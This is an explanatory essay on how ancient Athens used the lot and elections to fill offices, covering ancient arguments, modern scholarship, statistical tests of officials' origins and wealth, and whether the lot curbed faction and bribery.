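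The pamphlet calls for some caution. Osborne, in *The Old Oligarch*, notes that nothing outside the text shows directly who wrote it or when. The writer also thought the poor cared only about their own advantage, so he was bound to find a selfish motive. But he had no wish to flatter democrats, and here he credits them with good sense. Aristotle's list of paid offices, compiled about a century later, is consistent with the pamphlet's remark about salaries, since it includes jurors, councillors and archons but not generals.

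The Athenians did not hold elections for every office where failure would be dangerous. Attica depended on imported grain, and a failure of supply could have been as disastrous as a lost battle, yet the Athenians used the lot to choose all the officials who policed the grain trade. At some point they increased the number of Corn Commissioners from ten to thirty-five, but they continued to choose them by lot.

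The Athenians probably chose between lot and election according to how much an official had to decide for himself. A Corn Commissioner checked that the price of bread matched the price of wheat. He had colleagues, and the Assembly discussed the grain supply in every tenth of the year. A general on campaign might have to decide within an hour whether to fight, without being able to consult anyone in Athens. *Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* (1984) similarly concludes that election was better when a few people had to make important decisions.

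Having ten men on a board limited the harm from a bad draw among the ordinary magistrates, but it gave less protection with the generals, because five of them had fixed jobs. If a fifth of the candidates had been unfit to command, choosing by lot would have given at least one of those jobs to an unfit man in about two years out of three.

Elections also let the city keep a good commander, which was an advantage in war. If a hundred men had wanted the ten generalships, a lottery would have given last year's best general only a 1 in 10 chance of serving again, even with no limit on terms. This does less to explain why some civil posts were elected, because a man could hold a civil post only once, whether it was elected, like treasurer, or allotted, like market inspector.

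Wealth is another possible reason for electing some officials. A rich official could repay money he had lost or stolen, and had property the city could seize. Dinarchus, a speechwriter of the 320s, claims that the laws expected a general to own land in Attica and have legitimate children, which would have given him good reasons not to run away. But the clearest example of wealth as security is the old law that reserved the treasurerships of Athena for the richest class, and the Athenians filled those posts by lot, so they could require property without holding an election.

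Wealth mattered more when officials had to spend their own money. The ten superintendents of the Dionysia, the great theatre festival, used to be elected and paid for the procession themselves. By the time of Aristotle's treatise, the city gave them 100 minas and chose one man from each tribe by lot. That comes to 1,000 drachmas each, or about 667 days' wages for a labourer who earned nine obols a day. Public money made it possible to use the lot, because hardly any ordinary citizen could have afforded the post if the procession had cost as much before.

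No single reason explains why all these offices were elected. The reading clerk had no power and needed only a clear voice. Two of the four superintendents of the Mysteries had to come from the priestly families of the Eumolpidae and the Ceryces, so family tradition mattered more for that office than danger or money. The strongest reason for electing generals is that they needed good judgement in dangerous situations. Election was still more attractive because voters could re-elect a successful general.

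### Did the lot for archons make the generals powerful?

In the early fifth century the archons were still the chief magistrates, and one of them, the polemarch, commanded the army. By the middle of the century the generals mattered far more. Many historians have connected this with the reform of 487/6, when the Athenians began to draw the archons by lot. In their view, ambitious men lost interest in a post they could win only by luck and stood for the generalship instead.

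This is less certain because the Athenians had started electing a general from each new tribe in 501/0, some fourteen years before they chose the archons by lot in 487/6. Nobody knows whether they already meant the generals to replace the polemarch. H. T. Wade-Gery argued in 1933 that Cleisthenes had created the generals for that purpose. Ernst Badian distrusted such theories. In *Archons and Strategoi*, first published in 1971, he doubted that the reform of 487/6 ruined the archonship and argued that Cleisthenes had made the drastic changes.

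One of Badian's arguments concerns Themistocles, who was archon in 493/2 and later led Athens against the Persian invasion. Ancient biographers liked to embellish the careers of famous men but made nothing of his archonship, so Badian infers that it was not very important. Kelly (1978), in *The Athenian Archonship 508/7 – 487/6 B.C.*, disagrees about the evidence because he thinks Thucydides connects the first work on the walls of Piraeus with that archonship. If so, an archon could still start a major public project six years before the reform.

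Herodotus reports that at Marathon in 490 the ten generals were split over whether to attack the Persians, and that the polemarch, Callimachus, settled the matter with an eleventh vote. He also says that Callimachus held his post by lot, which conflicts with Aristotle's statement that the archons before 487/6 were elected.

Badian proposes that the Athenians elected a group of archons, who then drew lots for their posts, as Roman magistrates drew lots for their duties. Kelly points out that other scholars had been proposing this since 1865, and he is less willing to trust Herodotus's account of the battle. If Badian is right, the Athenians were already choosing the polemarch by lot from among the elected archons. They would hardly have done that if they still expected him to run a war alone.

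The reform itself also suggests that the Athenians already relied on the generals, and the polemarch had probably lost some of his military importance by then. Otherwise they are unlikely to have started choosing their commander-in-chief by lot only three years after Marathon, with Persia still a threat.

The lot must still have sped up the change, because an archon could no longer claim that the people had chosen him. But the archonship would have been a poor base for a career anyway if a man could hold it only once. That rule is certain only for a later period, though Badian thinks it probably applied this early, since Cleisthenes never held the post again after his reforms succeeded.

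*Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* suggests two motives for the reform. Only rich men could then be archons. When the people elected the archons, they could choose rich men who sympathised with the poor, and the lot may have been a conservative attempt to stop this. Or the reformers may have wanted to weaken the archonship by removing the authority that came from winning a vote. According to the article, there is no firm evidence for either motive.

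### Would anyone choose a pilot by lot?

The best-known objection to the lot compares governing a city to piloting a ship. In Xenophon's *Memorabilia*, an accuser claims that Socrates taught his companions to despise the laws by calling it foolish to appoint officials by lot. According to the accuser, Socrates argued that nobody would choose a pilot or any other craftsman that way, even though their mistakes do far less harm than mistakes in government. Xenophon denies that such talk made young men violent, but he does not deny that Socrates said it.

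The argument can be set out in steps.

1. Steering a ship takes a skill that most people lack.
2. A lot does not favour those who have the skill, so it is foolish to choose a pilot by lot.
3. Governing a city also takes a skill that most people lack.
4. Mistakes in government do even more harm than mistakes at sea.
5. The officials whom Athens draws by lot steer the city as a pilot steers a ship.
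6. It is therefore even more foolish to choose those officials by lot.

The Athenians agreed that a ship's pilot should not be chosen by lot, and they elected their generals for the same reason. Buchstein (2015), in *Countering the "Democracy Thesis"*, therefore disputes the assumption that officials chosen by lot had a pilot's power, arguing that they all sat on boards and that Athens elected its leaders. Hansen, whom Demont quotes, goes further and thinks the Athenians used the lot precisely so that there would be no "captains of the ship of state".

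This is a good reply for most magistrates. A man who inspected weights in the market did not direct the city's affairs. But Buchstein overstates it, because some officials chosen by lot acted alone. The chief archon protected orphans and could fine people who mistreated them, and the king archon handled murder cases. Their duties were narrow and they had to send serious cases to a court, which is a better defence of the lot than the claim that every official sat on a board.

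Buchstein also objects that Socrates ignored the examination before office. This is less persuasive, since the examination checked such things as whether a candidate had paid his taxes and hardly tested his ability.

A critic could also say that the generals were not really in charge. They commanded the fleet, but the Assembly decided whether to go to war and where to send the ships. Citizens attended the Assembly without being elected or chosen by lot, so defending the lot for minor offices does not answer this criticism. The Council is harder to defend, because its members were chosen by lot and prepared everything the Assembly voted on. Its defenders would have to rely on its size, discussion among its members, and the Assembly's freedom to reject its proposals.

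Socrates' demand for knowledge also counts against elections. Elsewhere in the *Memorabilia* he says that true rulers are those who know how to rule, not those chosen by the crowd or by lot. As Buchstein observes, he does not explain how people with this knowledge would get into office. If most citizens cannot recognise a good ruler, voting will not reliably find one. The comparison therefore supports looking for expertise, but does not fully justify replacing the lot with a vote.

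Plato's *Protagoras* contains the main argument against treating government as a craft. Socrates says that when the Assembly discusses shipbuilding, the Athenians listen only to shipbuilders and shout down anyone else. When it discusses how to run the city, a carpenter, a cobbler or a rich merchant may speak, and nobody objects that he has no training. He takes this as a sign that Athenians do not think political ability can be taught.

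The sophist Protagoras, a professional teacher, replies with a story. Early humans had crafts but could not live together, because they kept wronging one another. Zeus sent Hermes to give them justice and a sense of shame. Hermes asked whether to give these to only a few people, like the crafts, since one doctor is enough for many people. Zeus told him to give everyone a share, since cities could not exist if only a few had them. Protagoras adds that people learn these qualities from everyone around them, as children learn Greek.

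If Protagoras is right, governing does not depend on a skill that most people lack, and the comparison with a pilot fails. The story supports letting everyone speak and vote, and it is a strong argument for large juries, which had to decide what was just. It is a weaker defence of drawing magistrates by lot, which Protagoras does not discuss. A man can have a sound sense of justice and still be unable to do accounts. Protagoras also accepts that some people have more political ability than others, and he charged high fees for improving it.

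Plato later accepted a limited use of the lot. In the *Laws*, the citizens elect six candidates for city warden, all from the richest class, and then draw three of them by lot. Chance therefore decides only among men the voters already consider good enough. This partly answers the objection that no one would choose a ship's pilot by lot, but restricting the post to the richest class would have excluded most of the Athenians who actually held such posts.

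## Did the lot make office more equal?

Plato's draw for city wardens gave six finalists the same chance, but all six had to be rich. A lot can be fair to the candidates and still keep most people out of office. Four kinds of equality are relevant to Athens:

- Equal chances: every candidate in a draw is as likely to win as any other.
- Equal access: every citizen can become a candidate.
- Equal turns: citizens hold roughly the same amount of office over their lives.
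- Resemblance: the men in office at any one time are similar to the citizens as a whole, for example in where they come from and how rich they are.

The lot guaranteed only equal chances, and only among men in the same draw, so candidates for the Council had different odds in different demes. Other rules excluded women, metics, slaves and younger citizens, and access also depended on whether a man could spare the time.

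Equal turns in office depended mostly on term limits. Suppose 100 men enter a draw for ten posts every year for thirty years, and a man can win any number of times. Each man serves three times on average, but about 4 per cent never serve and about 7 per cent serve six times or more. If nobody may hold a post twice, all 100 men have served by the end of the tenth year, and the lot decides only the order in which they serve.

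How closely the men chosen by lot resemble the citizen body depends on who volunteers. If a tenth of the citizens are rich, and rich men are three times as likely as others to volunteer, a quarter of the candidates will be rich. On average, a quarter of the men chosen will be rich too.

The size of the body matters too, and the Council of 500 could resemble the citizens more closely than a single board could. A group that makes up a tenth of the candidates will have nobody on a board of ten about 35 per cent of the time, but in a single draw for 500 places it will get between 37 and 63 of them about 95 per cent of the time.

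### What ancient writers claimed

In A. D. Godley's translation of Herodotus (1920), a Persian nobleman called Otanes recommends the lot and argues that rule by the multitude has the loveliest of names, equality. Otanes is contrasting popular rule with monarchy, so he doesn't explain why a lot would be more equal than an election.

The Greek word for equality here is *isonomia*, from the words for "equal" and "law". Buchstein objects that Herodotus knew the word *demokratia* but did not use it in this passage. The objection is minor because Otanes is plainly talking about rule by the people.

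In Euripides' play *The Suppliants*, Theseus, a legendary king of Athens, comes closer to the idea of equal turns when he says that the people rule by taking turns in yearly office. In Demont's reading, this is an answer to the charge that men drawn by lot were incompetent, because the people as a whole held power and no individual held it for long.

In the *Politics* (1317b), Aristotle lists the features of democracy. Everyone chooses the officials from among everyone, all rule over each man and each man rules over all in his turn, and the city uses the lot for every office that does not need experience or skill. Offices have no property qualification, or only a low one. Since the list includes equal access and equal turns as well as the lot, Aristotle evidently did not think the lot alone made a city democratic.

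In another passage (1294b), Aristotle reports that people regard the lot as democratic and election as oligarchic. Buchstein points out that Aristotle is listing accepted opinions here while explaining how to mix two kinds of constitution, though modern writers often quote the remark as Aristotle's own view.

In *Laws*, Plato (1926) objects that equal chances are the wrong kind of equality. He distinguishes between an equality that treats everyone alike, which any lawgiver can produce by drawing lots, and one that gives greater honours to better men. He thinks that treating unequal people equally produces an unequal result, and that this fills cities with feuds. He accepts the lot only to keep the peace, and wants the city to use it as little as possible.

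This argument needs some way of telling who the better men are. Plato admits that the better kind of equality is hard to recognise. In practice, his rules often rely on property classes. His imaginary city would choose its council of 360 as follows:

1. The citizens vote for candidates from one property class a day for four days, beginning with the richest.
2. On the fifth day, they all vote again to reduce the list to 180 men from each class.
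3. A lot selects half of the men on each list, and those who pass an examination serve for a year.

Every man on the final list has a 50 per cent chance of being drawn, but each class gets ninety seats regardless of its size. If the poorest class had four times as many men as the richest, a man in the richest class would be four times as likely as a man in the poorest to sit on the council.

The voting rules favour the rich as well. When the citizens choose candidates from the poorest class, members of the two richest classes must vote or pay a fine, while poorer men need not vote. In Plato's text all the classes vote on each class's candidates, so rich voters help choose the councillors who sit for the poor. Buchstein, by contrast, describes each class as electing its own councillors. Aristotle thought that compelling the rich to vote in this way, but not the poor, made the system oligarchic.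 He did not object to combining voting with the lot, which he considered common to oligarchy and democracy.

The orator Isocrates also preferred the equality that rewards merit, but he claimed it was more democratic. In the *Areopagiticus*, he praises the Athenians of earlier times for selecting the best and ablest men instead of filling offices "by lot from all the citizens". He argues that a lot would often give office to supporters of oligarchy, whereas the people could choose men loyal to the democracy. His wording would allow a draw among preselected candidates, which Athens had once used for its archons.

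Isocrates had a good point that election gave voters more control than the lot. If a tenth of the candidates favoured oligarchy, a lot would give them about a tenth of the posts, while a majority of voters could keep them out altogether. The lot gives every candidate the same chance because nobody chooses the winner. But Athenians could already reject a man they thought disloyal at the examination before office. Isocrates' translator points out that he also oversimplifies the history, since Athens changed its methods of selection several times.

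### Did democrats value the lot for its equality?

Bernard Manin's *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997) makes the best-known modern case for the lot as a form of equality. Manin argues that a lot gives everyone who wants a post an equal probability of getting it, which an election does not, because voters prefer candidates who stand out in some way. A lot still cannot give everyone equal power, because only one man gets the post. Manin also writes that "countless sources" presented the lot as typical of democracy.

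Buchstein disputes the second claim, arguing that critics of democracy tied it to the lot more than its supporters did. In the *Republic*, for example, Plato describes a "democratic" man who gives in to each pleasure as it comes, as if it were a magistrate drawn by lot. The Old Oligarch mentions the lot and election together as ways of sharing out offices.

Pericles' Funeral Oration praises Athens but never mentions the lot. In the translation Buchstein uses, Pericles says the Athenians honour a man for excellence and not "in rotation". In Richard Crawley's older translation, Pericles contrasts merit with social class, so the line may not be about rotation.

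Pericles' silence about the lot is notable, but he was an elected general honouring the war dead. Buchstein concedes that the speech may prove nothing, because it praises the city rather than its institutions. Most of the comments on the lot come from critics, which is unsurprising given that no treatise by a democrat survives.

One of those critics provides evidence against Buchstein. Equality by Lot (2014) reproduces a passage from *Dissoi Logoi*, an anonymous Greek work usually dated to the end of the fifth century, whose writer says that some popular orators wanted to assign offices by lot. He objects by asking why they don't assign their slaves' jobs the same way, so that the cook might drive the team and the driver might cook. He would have had little reason to attack this proposal if nobody had made it. But he does not record the orators' reasons, so the passage can't confirm that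 they cared about equality.

Buchstein's reading of Aristotle is stronger. The *Politics* sorts methods of appointment into eighteen combinations, according to who chooses, whom they choose from, and whether they use a vote, a lot or both. Aristotle calls a method democratic if everyone appoints from among everyone, whether by vote or by lot, so it is hard to claim that he thought elections were always oligarchic.

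Aristotle may still have thought the lot had a special connection with democracy. In the *Rhetoric*, he defines democracy as the constitution in which people distribute offices by lot. Buchstein concedes that the connection is obvious there, and that a democracy of the kind described in the *Politics* is hard to imagine without any use of the lot.

*Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* presents the lot as an important expression of the Athenians' commitment to equality, and as more egalitarian than election. The historian E. S. Staveley had thought instead that the Athenians mainly wanted to take turns, and that the lot was just the most convenient way to decide whose turn it was. The article accepts that taking turns was an important democratic principle but argues that the lot would have mattered in its own right.

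Athenian practice supports treating the lot and rotation separately. Men served as public arbitrators in their sixtieth year, so the Athenians could share a duty without drawing lots for it. They also applied the one-term rule to elected civil officials. They could have filled every civil office by election with strict term limits, but they usually used the lot instead. That is hard to explain if they cared only about taking turns. Equality is one possible reason, though they may also have wanted to prevent quarrels or bribery.

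Buchstein and the defenders of the lot disagree less than it first appears. He accepts that the lot can be democratic if each man has the same number of lots and every citizen may take part. The 1984 article likewise says that the lot is not democratic unless all citizens are eligible. Demont similarly argues that the lot was an old aristocratic practice that became democratic as the Athenians widened the group of candidates. He also notes that the surviving stone kleroteria date from a time when some governments at Athens opened office only to a social elite. The machine would have given each candidate an equal chance under those governments too.

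### Where the officials came from

A comparison of actual officials is better evidence of the lot's effects than anything these writers say. Taylor tested whether officials resembled the citizens in the location of their demes. She divided the demes into those in or near the city, within about two hours' walk, and those in the rest of Attica, and estimated each group's share of the citizens from its seats on the Council. The city demes had 123 of the 489 seats she could assign, so about 25 per cent of officials should have come from them if location made no difference.

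She checked this with a chi-square test, which measures how far the actual numbers are from the expected ones. For each group, one squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by the expected number, and then adds up the results. Of the 111 generals in her sample, 41 came from city demes, against an expected 27.92. The calculation is:

(41 − 27.92)² / 27.92 + (70 − 83.08)² / 83.08 = 8.19

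With two groups, a result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5 per cent of the time, and a result of 8.19 or more about 0.4 per cent of the time. Taylor repeated the test for several other groups.

| Group | Method | Men in sample | From city demes | Expected | Chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generals | Vote | 111 | 41 | 27.9 | 8.19 |
| Secretaries of the Council before 363 | Vote | 63 | 24 | 15.9 | 5.60 |
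| Candidates for ostracism | Vote | 102 | 47 | 25.7 | 23.72 |
| Treasurers of Athena and of the Other Gods | Lot | 250 | 67 | 62.9 | 0.36 |
| Secretaries after 363 | Lot | 32 | 5 | 8.1 | 1.54 |
| Jurors | Lot | 73 | 17 | 18.4 | 0.13 |

Men from city demes appear more often than expected in all three groups that involved voting. None of the three allotted groups differs significantly from the citizens as a whole. The candidates for ostracism are the weakest comparison, because voters were choosing whom to exile rather than who should hold office.

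The comparison between generals and treasurers is also less decisive than it appears in the table. Taylor tested each group against the citizens, not against the other group. A direct test of the generals against the treasurers gives a chi-square of about 3.77, just below the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the data on these two groups do not quite establish that voting and the lot had different effects.

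The secretaries are better evidence, because Athens changed the method of selection for the same job. Until the 360s, the Athenians elected a new secretary from the members of the Council for each tenth of the year. After that, they drew one secretary a year by lot from all the citizens. The share of secretaries from city demes fell from 38 per cent to 16 per cent, and a direct test of this change gives about 5.05, above the threshold for statistical significance.

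The earlier secretaries came from the Council, where deme quotas already spread membership across Attica. City men still won more than their share of the secretaryships, so a shortage of councillors from distant demes can't alone explain the bias. But the sample of later secretaries is small, and the term length and the pool of candidates changed along with the method of selection.

#### What might distort the result

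Athens filled about 1,240 generalships between 480/79 and 357/6, when it chose generals by tribe, though many men served more than once. Historians often mention generals because they did something memorable, whereas many treasurers appear in inscriptions that list a whole board. If famous generals were more likely than other generals to come from city demes, the surviving names would exaggerate the bias towards those demes.

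The board of generals for 441/0 avoids this problem because all ten members are known. They included Pericles and the playwright Sophocles, and seven of the ten came from city demes. If each place had a 25 per cent chance of going to a city man, seven or more would do so in only about one year in 300. But this is a single year, and Taylor acknowledges that the pattern on individual boards may be chance.

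The Council quotas are another source of error. If the city demes had 29 per cent of the citizens instead of 25, the result for the generals would no longer be statistically significant. It is somewhat reassuring that 27 per cent of the treasurers came from city demes, close to the 25 per cent expected from the quotas.

A man's deme was also an imperfect guide to where he lived. Demosthenes belonged to the deme of Paiania but had property in Piraeus, and Themistocles, from Phrearrhioi, supposedly had a house in the city. Taylor thinks historians have overestimated how many people moved permanently. If many had moved, the test would probably understate the advantage of living near the city, because it would count some city residents as country men. But the advantage may have come from family connections in a city deme rather than from living close to the Assembly.

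Re-election is harder to rule out as an explanation. A general could keep his post for years, which made it attractive to ambitious men from leading city families, while a treasurer could serve only one term. Taylor acknowledges that this may explain part of the difference. Even if Athens had elected its treasurers, they might have come from a wider area, because the one-term limit would have forced voters to keep finding new men.

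She suggests that city candidates did well partly because more of their neighbours came to vote. Her own evidence gives this only limited support, since men who proposed decrees in the Assembly came from all over Attica in roughly the expected proportions. But these men may not have been typical of those who attended, and attendance may have differed on election days. Men from distant demes may also have been less willing to stand for election because fewer voters knew them, a disadvantage that selection by lot would have removed.

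### Wealth and pay

Elections gave many offices to rich men. Of 631 known elections, 61 per cent chose men known to have performed liturgies, costly public services such as paying for a chorus. Counting each man once, Taylor finds that 42 per cent of the 305 known winners had performed liturgies. Her figures imply that these men won about three elections each on average, while the others won about 1.4.

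Even the lower figure is far above the share of such men among the citizens. In the 350s the Athenians made the 1,200 richest citizens pay for the fleet, and these men were about 4 to 6 per cent of citizens. The surviving record probably exaggerates the gap, because rich men were more likely to leave traces. But it may also miss some rich men, since many liturgies went unrecorded.

There is no equally good evidence that the lot brought poorer men into office. The treasurers cannot be used to show this, because the law reserved their posts for the richest class, at least until the Athenians stopped enforcing it. Since most generals were also rich, it is useful to compare where the two groups came from, but the lot could spread the treasurerships across Attica without opening them to the poor.

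The evidence from the secretaries is also inconclusive. Taylor notes that seven of the nine secretaries known to be wealthy served while Athens still elected them. However, about two-thirds of all the secretaries in her sample served in that period, so about six of the nine would be expected to have done so even if election favored the wealthy no more than the lot did.

The Council is the best place to look for a wider social range, because it needed so many men. Councillors could serve only two terms, which limited how many seats the very rich could take. On Hansen's survival rates, about 31 of the richest 1,200 citizens would have turned thirty each year. If all of them had served two full terms, they would have filled about 62 of the 500 seats, or an eighth. The term limit therefore guaranteed that most councillors came from outside the richest group, and it would have done so even if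 the Athenians had elected the Council.

The limit did not guarantee that the poorest citizens got their share. *Lot as a Democratic Device of Selection* estimates that poorer men were slightly under-represented on the Council and in the courts of the fourth century. The article still describes both bodies as close to a cross-section of the Assembly, partly because the sources mention no lasting conflict of interest between them. The lack of recorded conflict is weak evidence, since only a minority of citizens regularly attended the Assembly, and the same kinds of people may have been missing from all three bodies.

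Pay made it easier for poorer men to become candidates, but it did not fully replace their lost earnings. Aristotle gives a councillor's pay as five obols a day. A labourer who would otherwise have earned nine obols lost nearly half his income on each day he attended, and one who could have earned fifteen lost two-thirds. A man with slaves or tenants working his land might have lost nothing.

Ancient critics assumed that pay affected who took part. Aristotle considered it aristocratic that officials in Carthage served without salaries and were not chosen by lot. Isocrates complained that Athenians had once been reluctant to hold office, but that in his own day nearly everyone begged for it. He blamed this on men who hoped to profit from public funds, and his translator takes this to mean public pay. The complaint is partisan, but it suggests that pay attracted people who would otherwise have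 stayed away.

Jury service attracted different people because it was easier to combine with other work and had no limit on terms. According to the 1984 article, fifth-century juries may have had too many older and poorer men, because a small daily payment was worth more to them than to a man who could earn a full wage. The lot gave every juror in the pool an equal chance, but if the article is right, the rate of pay strongly influenced who joined the pool.

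## Did the lot limit faction and bribery?

Defenders of the lot also claim that it made Athens hard for an organised group to take over or for a rich man to buy. Crochetière thinks the Athenians adopted it mainly to stop any faction from growing strong enough to threaten the democracy. A draw could have had this effect because it gave rival groups no election to organise for, left little time to bribe a man before he took up his post, and brought in officials with no following of their own, who could not rival the Assembly.

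### No election to organise for

Aristotle reports in the *Politics* (1303a) that the people of Heraea, a city in the Peloponnese, switched from elections to the lot because the winners were the men who had canvassed for votes. The Historian's Hut's *Ancient Heraea's Chance Battle Against Bribery* (2024) describes these men as buying votes, but the sentence it quotes from Aristotle mentions only soliciting votes. Taylor translates the Greek word, *eritheia*, as "intrigue", which may or may not have involved money. Aristotle does not record whether the change worked.

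Dowlen (2009), in *Sorting Out Sortition*, builds a general theory on the same idea. He calls a draw arational because reasons, good or bad, play no part in it. A voter may respond to a speech, a threat or a bribe, but none of these affects which ticket is drawn from a chest. Dowlen thinks this protects the selection from anyone who wants to use it for private or partisan ends, whatever the lottery's organisers intended. He treats other benefits, such as wider participation, as secondary. Elsewhere he calls the stage at which reasons are excluded the "blind break". Equality by Lot's *The Blind Break and the Invisible Hand, Part 1* (2013) attributes the same view to another political theorist, Peter Stone.

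The theory describes the draw itself well, but people at Athens also made decisions before and after it. Democratic Audit's *Heads or Tails* therefore goes too far in claiming that chance removes "any form of bias or human agency". A group could improve its odds by persuading more of its members to stand. If 40 of 100 candidates belonged to it, recruiting another 20 would raise its share from 40 to 50 per cent. In an election, the extra candidates might have split the group's vote, so in this respect the lot gave a group more reason to organise.

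After the draw, enemies could attack the winner at his examination, as they did when they kept Leodamas out of the archonship. In *Election by Lot at Athens*, Headlam argues that the Athenians had designed the examination only to check legal qualifications. He thinks its use against suspected oligarchs was an abuse that developed after the revolutions of the late fifth century. If he is right, some of the partisan contest moved from the selection to the examination.

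In *Constitutional choice in ancient Athens*, Tridimas (2012) asks why self-interested people would give up elections. In his model, a citizen weighs the effort of choosing candidates against the benefit he expects from what they do in office. He also finds that men who want office may all agree to selection by lot when they would not all agree to an election.

Suppose ten equally popular men want a post worth 1,000 drachmas, and an election would cost each of them 60 drachmas in canvassing. Each man can expect 100 drachmas on average from a lot but only 40 from an election, so all ten prefer the lot. If one of them is popular enough to have a 50 per cent chance of being elected, he can expect 440 drachmas from an election and will oppose the lot. The lot is therefore easier to introduce among evenly matched rivals than when one of them is dominant. This could explain why leading families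 accepted it for the archonship, but no evidence survives that they reasoned this way.

### Little time for a bribe

The lot did most to prevent bribery in the courts, where a litigant could not know his jurors before the day of the trial. Owen and Smith (2018) also take this view in *Sortition, Rotation and Mandate*. The lot did much less to protect the boards of magistrates. Everyone knew who the market inspectors were during their year in office, so a trader with false weights had plenty of time to try to bribe one.

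The lot made it harder to bribe a magistrate before his selection. If fifty men stood for one place on a board, a merchant who wanted to be sure of bribing the future official would have had to pay all fifty. If he paid only one, he would have had a 2 per cent chance of paying the right man. In an election with two strong candidates, he could have paid both.

A candidate could also use money to get rid of his rivals. Aeschines' charge that Demosthenes bought his seat on the Council may be an example. Taylor takes it to mean that Demosthenes bribed members of his deme not to stand. If that left too few candidates to need a draw, it would fit Aeschines' claim that the lot never fell on Demosthenes. Headlam doubts the story. He thinks Aeschines would have made more of a real offence, and was probably just annoyed at Demosthenes' luck.

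Whether or not the charge is true, it suggests, as does the sale of offices by demes, that a draw in a small deme could have been easier to fix than a large election. With twelve candidates for the three seats of Halimous, a man needed only nine others to withdraw to be certain of a seat, whereas he might have needed more than 3,000 supporters to win a vote in an Assembly of 6,000.

Headlam saw another possible sign of weak competition in the surviving lists of fourth-century councillors. Two pairs of brothers and a father and son served together, which he thought could hardly be a coincidence. If two brothers stood for a deme's three seats against ten other candidates, they had a 4.5 per cent chance of both winning. With only two other candidates, the chance rose to 50 per cent. Some demes may therefore have had hardly more candidates than seats, in which case the lot would have excluded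 few people. But nobody knows how many pairs of relatives stood and failed.

The same lists also count against the idea that powerful men packed the Council. Headlam found no leading politicians in them, and a large proportion of the names belong to otherwise unknown men.

### Officials who could not rival the Assembly

Headlam's own explanation of the lot is mainly about power. He compares the Athenian people to a king who governs in person and uses his officials as clerks. He argues that such a system could have no powerful officials, because any independent authority would have taken power from the Assembly. Hansen also thinks the Athenians used the lot to limit officials' power.

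The Council was the greatest danger because it prepared the Assembly's business. Headlam argues that a council with "a spirit and desires of its own" could have taken over policymaking and left the Assembly only to approve or reject its plans. He credits the lot with preventing this. Since leading politicians could not count on getting a seat, they made their proposals in the Assembly, and the Council often only put these into proper form.

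A decree of 325 BC illustrates the relationship between the Assembly and the Council. The Athenians were sending an expedition to found a colony in the Adriatic, and they ordered the Council to meet on the quay every day until the ships left. The Council could punish unruly captains and add to the decree if something was missing, but it could not overturn anything the people had decided. The Assembly also elected ten men to join the Council in supervising the fitting out of the ships.

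This is good evidence that the Council was subordinate, but it does not show that the lot was the cause. An elected council with the same short terms and daily change of president might have been almost as weak.

Headlam's account of the generals strengthens this objection, because he finds it remarkable that even they never became independent of the Assembly. If the voters chose ten generals who wanted war, the Assembly could still make peace the next month, and the generals would have to carry out a policy they disliked. The Assembly could evidently control officials it had elected, mainly because it met so often.

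The lot may also have been less necessary as a protection against bribery because ordinary magistrates had little power over policy. A politician who could persuade the Assembly did not need an office, and few men would have spent much money to get an ordinary magistracy, whether the city filled it by lot or by vote.

### How many posts could a group win?

Suppose an organised group supplies 40 per cent of the candidates for every post. The group has a 40 per cent chance of getting a single post filled by lot. It has about a 17 per cent chance of winning six or more places on a board of ten, and about a 2.5 in a million chance of winning a majority of the 500 seats on the Council.

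The table shows the results for groups of different sizes. It treats each place as a separate draw with the same odds, so it leaves out differences between demes.

| Group's share of candidates | Chance of a single post | Six or more places out of ten | A majority of 500 seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 5% | Practically none |
| 40% | 40% | 17% | About 2.5 in a million |
| 45% | 45% | 26% | About 1% |
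| 60% | 60% | 63% | Practically certain |

A minority will find it very hard to control a large body chosen by lot, but a group with 60 per cent of the candidates will almost always control it. A board of ten is much less protected against minority control. When the lot fills a single post, it can even help a minority, because a group with 40 per cent of the candidates will get the post two years out of five on average, while in an election a united majority of voters could keep that group out every time.

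Elections have a different weakness, because a majority that votes as a bloc can win every post. Under some rules a minority can do the same. If 2,400 out of 6,000 voters support one list of candidates and the rest split equally between two other lists, the first group leads for every post with 40 per cent of the vote. Historians know too little about how the Assembly counted hands in elections to say whether a minority could have done this at Athens.

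A group also does not need a majority of the seats to dominate a council. Suppose that fifty of the 500 councillors always vote together, while each of the other 450 votes as if by tossing a coin. The fifty would then be on the winning side about 99 per cent of the time. Real councillors did not vote at random, and on many questions most of them would have agreed. But the example shows that an organised minority could have had a good deal of influence on a Council chosen fairly by lot.

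### The political clubs and the coup of 411

Athens had organised political groups. Thucydides mentions sworn clubs whose members helped one another in lawsuits and in seeking office. Taylor connects these clubs with the *hetaireiai*, circles of friends of equal standing, and thinks the offices they sought were elected ones. That reading supports the idea that factions organised where there were votes to win, although the clubs also worked in the courts, where the jurors came from a pool chosen by lot.

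In 411, during the war with Sparta, the politician Pisander went round the clubs and urged them to unite against the democracy. By Thucydides' account, the conspirators murdered several opponents. The Assembly and the Council continued to meet, but they discussed only what the conspirators had approved, and hardly anyone dared to object. The conspirators therefore controlled the business of a Council chosen by lot without needing a majority of its seats.

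A frightened Assembly then voted to hand the government to a new body of 400. Five men chose a hundred members, and each of these chose three more. The Four Hundred went to the council chamber with hidden daggers and 120 young supporters. They had brought the councillors' pay for the rest of the year's term, and told them to take it and leave. The councillors left without a struggle.

The conspirators' removal of the Council is stronger evidence that a fair draw offers no protection against a group willing to use violence than that the lot had worked well. They had to remove the Council instead of packing it, but they would also have had to remove an elected Council that stayed loyal to the democracy. If Headlam is right that the lot gave Athens a Council without ambitions of its own, the lot may also have made the Council less likely to lead any resistance, though few unarmed councils would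 have done better.

The oligarchs were willing to draw lots among themselves. Thucydides reports that the Four Hundred chose their presiding officers by lot when they took over the council chamber. But they abolished pay for civilian office, which suggests that they cared more about who could take part than about whether officials were chosen by lot.

### Did the Athenians rig votes?

Taylor finds hardly any evidence of electoral corruption in the posts that Athens still filled by election. If the lot had been the city's main protection against such corruption, one would expect to find more of it there. Athenians often accused each other of taking money to speak in the Assembly, propose a decree or give certain advice on an embassy, but not of buying votes in an election.

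The closest thing to evidence of bribery in elections is Isocrates' complaint that the Athenians punished bribery with death yet elected the most blatant offenders as generals. Taylor points out that he probably meant their conduct in office, not how they had won it. A line in Aristophanes' *Acharnians* also implies that rich men could manipulate elections, but neither passage describes a particular case.

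The shortage of evidence for bribery in Athenian elections is surprising because Athenians voted by a show of hands, so a briber could have watched whether the men he had paid kept their promise. The Romans used a secret ballot in elections from 139 BC, yet candidates continued to compete with bribes.

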